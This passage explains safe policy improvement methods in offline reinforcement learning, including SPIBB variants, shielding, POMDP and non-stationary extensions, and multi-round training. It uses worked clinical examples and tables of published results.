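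DPRL doesn't require knowledge of the behaviour policy, as long as that policy remains available to make the decisions DPRL defers. With the intensive-care policy, doctors still make at least 95% of the decisions. A company can defer to its old software only if it keeps that software available. If nothing and nobody can take over, the designers would have to use an estimated policy for the deferred decisions, which would bring back the loss seen in SPIBB.

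The substitute must also behave like the policy in the records. DPRL estimates the value of a referral from what happened to past referred patients, including what experienced staff did after the scan. If less experienced doctors now take over after the scan, the recorded average overstates the value of a referral. Doctors may also change their habits once they see recommendations, and the guarantee doesn't cover either case.

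Evaluating the policy from existing records requires the behaviour probabilities. *Importance sampling*, a standard technique, weights each recorded episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. At deferred steps the two policies are identical, so those steps contribute a ratio of 1 whatever the probabilities are. Only the recommended steps require an estimate of how often the doctors chose the recommended treatment, and those treatments are frequent in the data because the count threshold excludes rare ones.

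Deferral also leaves more usable records. Suppose each patient gets three recommendations and the doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time. One patient in eight would match all three, or about 125 in 1,000 records. If the policy made a recommendation at all 58 steps, practically no patient would match. Zhang and colleagues saw this benefit with their 19 groups. The effective sample size for their learned policies was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three policies had better estimated results than the doctors, but the researchers warned that promising estimates don't guarantee that a treatment strategy is effective or even safe.

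Sharma and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate for the intensive-care test. It must also average over what the doctors might do at deferred steps, so it needs their action probabilities there too. They estimated those probabilities with a tree-based model and expected the estimates to be imperfect where the data were sparse. A silent trial would show how often doctors agree with the recommendations, but not what would have happened to the patients whose doctors chose something else.

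## Which risks does a count threshold leave open?

A high count means only that the records contain many examples of an action. Even with a good baseline and exact counts, the action may cause harm that the reward leaves out. It may also look better than it is because the records omit something important, or work less well now than it used to. If the policy is trained in several rounds and drops an action early, the later data may never include the examples that would bring it back. Extensions of SPIBB can limit harm and handle some kinds of missing information, but the main evidence on changing environments comes from a method that doesn't use counts.

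### Better on average but less safe

Suppose a clinic gives each of three treatments to a third of its patients and has thousands of records of each.

| Treatment | Success rate | Severe reactions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 1% |
| Y | 80% | 5% |
| Z | 78% | 2% |
| **Present mixture** | **76%** | **2.7%** |

If the reward counts only successes, SPIBB gives everyone treatment Y. The success rate rises to 80%, but severe reactions almost double, to 5%. This policy satisfies SPIBB's guarantee, which covers only the average return. More data would make the choice of Y more certain. Subtracting a penalty for each severe reaction helps only if the penalty is large enough. Y still ranks first when the penalty is half the value of a success, and Z overtakes it only at about two thirds of that value.

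Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, give each goal its own reward. The user still sets weights for the goals, but the new policy also has to do about as well as the baseline on every goal separately. The method combines Soft-SPIBB's budget with a constraint in each state:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big(\hat Q_k^{\pi_b}(s,a)-\hat V_k^{\pi_b}(s)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every goal } k.$$

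The bracketed term is the estimated advantage of action $a$ over the baseline for goal $k$. If the clinic puts all its weight on success, the best policy under this constraint gives Z to 78% of patients and Y to 22%. Success rises to 78.4% and severe reactions stay at 2.7%.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall on each goal is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and adding goals increases the error estimates only slightly. But the bound has the same form as the Soft-SPIBB theorem in which Scholl and colleagues found a gap, and it also relies on values from the estimated model, so it may have the same gap.

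Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids with pits, where one reward measured progress to the goal and the other counted steps spent in pits. A run failed if the policy did worse than the baseline on either reward. Planning for a single combined reward failed often at every dataset size. Adding only the constraint for each reward still led to many failures on small datasets. Adding the budget as well kept the failure rate below the 10% target, although a looser budget raised it.

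They also used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One goal was survival, and the other was to avoid treatments recorded fewer than 10 times for patients in the same clinical state.

| Policy | Survival score (maximum 100) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary planning, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
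| Multi-objective SPIBB, all weight on survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary planning, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the constraint stopped the policy from using rare treatments more often than the doctors did. With equal weights on the two goals, the constraint made little difference because ordinary planning did just as well. The scores are estimates from past records, and a survival score of 97.7 would mean almost everyone lived, which is hard to believe. The second goal also measures how unusual a treatment is, not how much harm it does.

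Deleting rare treatments from the data worked badly. Removing every state-action pair with fewer than 100 records lowered the survival score of ordinary planning to 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the doctors. Keeping those records and treating rarity as a separate goal gave a score of 86.8.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Multi-objective SPIBB compares harm with the baseline's own record, so a baseline that often enters forbidden states leaves the new policy free to do the same. A shield sets a limit that doesn't depend on the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes one from the dataset as follows:

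1. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and all the transitions that are possible.
2. For each possible transition, the program puts an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_T)/2n(s,a)}$ around the estimated probability. Here $\delta_T$ is the tolerated chance of error divided by the number of possible transitions.
3. For each action, it computes the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. It assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, but the safest choices after this action.
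4. It forbids the action if that chance is $1-\theta$ or lower, where $\theta$ is the risk that the user accepts.

The shield then removes forbidden actions from SPIBB's baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed actions. It also adds every forbidden state-action pair to the bootstrapped set, whatever its count, so the new policy copies the baseline's zero probability for that pair.

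Shielding the baseline can make rare actions more common. In the four-action state from earlier, the baseline's probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and fourth actions are rare. If the shield forbids the second action, the shielded baseline takes the first, third and fourth with probabilities 0.23, 0.43 and 0.33. SPIBB then copies 0.33 for the fourth action, although the policy that collected the data took it with probability 0.2. SPIBB's proof doesn't carry over directly to the shielded version because the shielded baseline did not collect the data.

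With little data, the shield relies mostly on what the user supplied. In Frozen Lake, which has 64 squares, four moves and three possible results for each move, a 10% tolerated chance of error gives an interval around each estimated probability of about ±0.07 after 1,000 observations and ±0.22 after 100. After three observations, the interval covers every probability from 0 to 1, so in the worst case the player falls into any hole that the move could reach. This helps explain why the shielded version does better on small datasets.

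The limit applies to each action separately and does not account for earlier risks. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield allows an action with a 15% chance of disaster if a safe route exists afterwards. A policy that takes three such actions in a row has a 39% chance of disaster. The guarantee also holds only if every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the program allows the action that comes closest to the limit and any others within a small margin of that action.

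The tests gave every unsafe state a negative reward and measured safety by the policies' returns, so they don't cover cases like treatment Y, where the more dangerous action has the higher return. A fixed $\theta$ also became less protective as the data grew because narrower intervals allowed more actions, and in some problems the shielded baseline's performance declined.

### When the record leaves something out

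Satija and colleagues warn that doctors may have acted on information missing from the sepsis data. This can make a well-tested treatment look harmful. Suppose a hospital's records describe 1,000 patients in the same way, but the doctors could see that half were severely ill and gave most of those patients an aggressive treatment. The treated patients could then have worse outcomes because they were sicker to begin with.

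| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given standard treatment | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Survival with standard treatment | 90% | 40% | 81% |
| Patients given aggressive treatment | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Survival with aggressive treatment | 96% | 60% | 64% |

The aggressive treatment is better for both groups, but it looks much worse in the records because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. SPIBB would choose the standard treatment for everyone and estimate survival at 81%. Actual survival would fall from 73% under the doctors to 65%, whereas giving everyone the aggressive treatment would raise it to 78%.

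Both counts are in the hundreds, so any practical threshold would allow this change. Ten times as many records would contain the same pattern. Decision Points RL, the method that defers to doctors, would make the same mistake, because the standard treatment's recorded average is above the doctors' 73%. Recording how ill each patient looked would solve the problem here.

A related problem arises when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw, but one observation isn't enough to identify the true state. Remembering earlier observations can help. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to such problems, known as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). It describes the behaviour policy as a *finite-state controller*, a policy with limited memory, and treats each combination of memory and current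 observation as a state. SPIBB then counts how often each action was taken in each combination.

Adding memory spreads the data over more states. If a sensor has ten possible readings, remembering the previous one turns 10 states into 100, each with a tenth of the records on average. This weakens the guarantee less than the tenfold increase suggests, because only ten combinations can follow any given one, one for each new reading. The error term therefore contains the factor $2^{10}$ instead of $2^{100}$. The guarantee holds only if a fixed number of recent observations contains all the useful information.

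One test used a maze in which different positions can look the same. The maze nearly meets this requirement with two observations, and SPIBB was reliable there even at a threshold of 5, except for a drop in the worst 1% of runs. The worst-1% figure is the average of only five runs, since there were 500 datasets of each size.

A harder test used a voicemail system that must work out from unreliable answers whether a user wants to keep a message. No fixed number of remembered observations is enough in this problem. When the policy used only the current observation, SPIBB performed worse than the behaviour policy. Raising the threshold to 50 did not fix this, but remembering one more observation at that threshold did. The behaviour policy's random choices had partly made up for its lack of memory, and SPIBB replaced them with fixed choices once it had enough data.

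Simão and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy depended only on the recorded history, so memory does not solve the hospital's problem in general. They mention separate methods for evaluating policies when hidden information influenced the decisions, but these methods need their own assumptions, such as a limit on how strong that influence was.

### When the environment changes

SPIBB gives old records as much weight as new ones, even if the results have changed. Suppose doctors divide patients equally between two antibiotics and have 1,000 records of each. The success rate of the first has fallen steadily from 90% to 50% as bacteria became resistant, while the second has stayed at 60%. The first has the higher average, 70%, so SPIBB gives it to everyone. Treatment then succeeds for 50% of the next patients, compared with 55% under the old policy.

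Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, judge a policy by its forecast performance instead of its past average. Their method, SPIN, estimates how well a new policy would have done in each past episode, fits a trend to those estimates and extends it to future episodes. It does the same for the existing policy, and switches only if the lower bound on the new policy's forecast is above the upper bound on the existing policy's. SPIN uses one part of the data to find the new policy and another to test it.

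The researchers compared SPIN with a similar test that doesn't account for change over time, on a simulated recommender system where users' interests follow a seasonal cycle. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the existing one, against a target of at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that ignores change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
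| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The method that ignored change was most dangerous when change was slow, because faster change made the estimates noisier and the test then kept the existing policy more often. SPIN's caution reduced its gains when nothing changed, but under slow change SPIN gained more than twice as much as the other method. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the two methods gained about the same, but only SPIN was safe.

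SPIN requires changes to be smooth and to have causes outside the policy's control. It therefore doesn't cover a sudden change of equipment, or bacteria that become resistant because the new policy uses one antibiotic more often. It also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them could lead to more unsafe choices.

A simple precaution for SPIBB is to count only recent records. The first antibiotic's success rate over its last 100 records is 52%, so SPIBB would probably choose the second. However, leaving out older records lowers every count, so more actions fall below the threshold.

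### Several rounds of training

Many systems are trained in rounds, with each new policy trained on data collected by the previous one. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB allows the new policy to drop rare actions, which can do lasting harm over several rounds.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients per round. It gives 96 of them a treatment with a known success rate of 70% and the other four a newer treatment with a true success rate of 80%. The count threshold is 20.

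After the first round, there is an 18% chance that the newer treatment has succeeded at most twice and looks worse. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB then drops it, and its count stays at 4. Otherwise, the algorithm can still drop it for the same reason after 8, 12 or 16 trials. The total chance of dropping it before its count reaches the threshold is about 35%.

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps giving the newer treatment to four patients per round, so the treatment reaches 20 trials after five rounds. There is about a 9% chance that it looks worse at that point, in which case $\Pi_b$-SPIBB drops it too.

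Repeated updates also weaken the safety guarantee, because each round compares the new policy only with the previous one. With $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, ten rounds could lower performance by 0.5 without any round exceeding its limit. The chance that at least one round exceeds its limit could be as high as 50%. Pooling records from different rounds breaks an assumption of SPIBB's proof, because the data then come from several policies.

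Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exploration needs careful control in this setting because using a bad policy for a whole round is unacceptable, but that the learner should not be too cautious either, since it will get more data. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, propose a way to balance exploration and caution in industrial control. They add a diversity criterion to the training objective so that each round collects more informative data, and a safety criterion that keeps the policy close to what the existing data cover.

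Advice from people can replace some of the exploration. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines annotations from a teacher with limits on how far the policy may move. Its results suggest that this makes better use of each batch while keeping improvements between rounds safe. In the clinic, a doctor who knew the newer treatment well could object when the policy was about to drop it after four trials.
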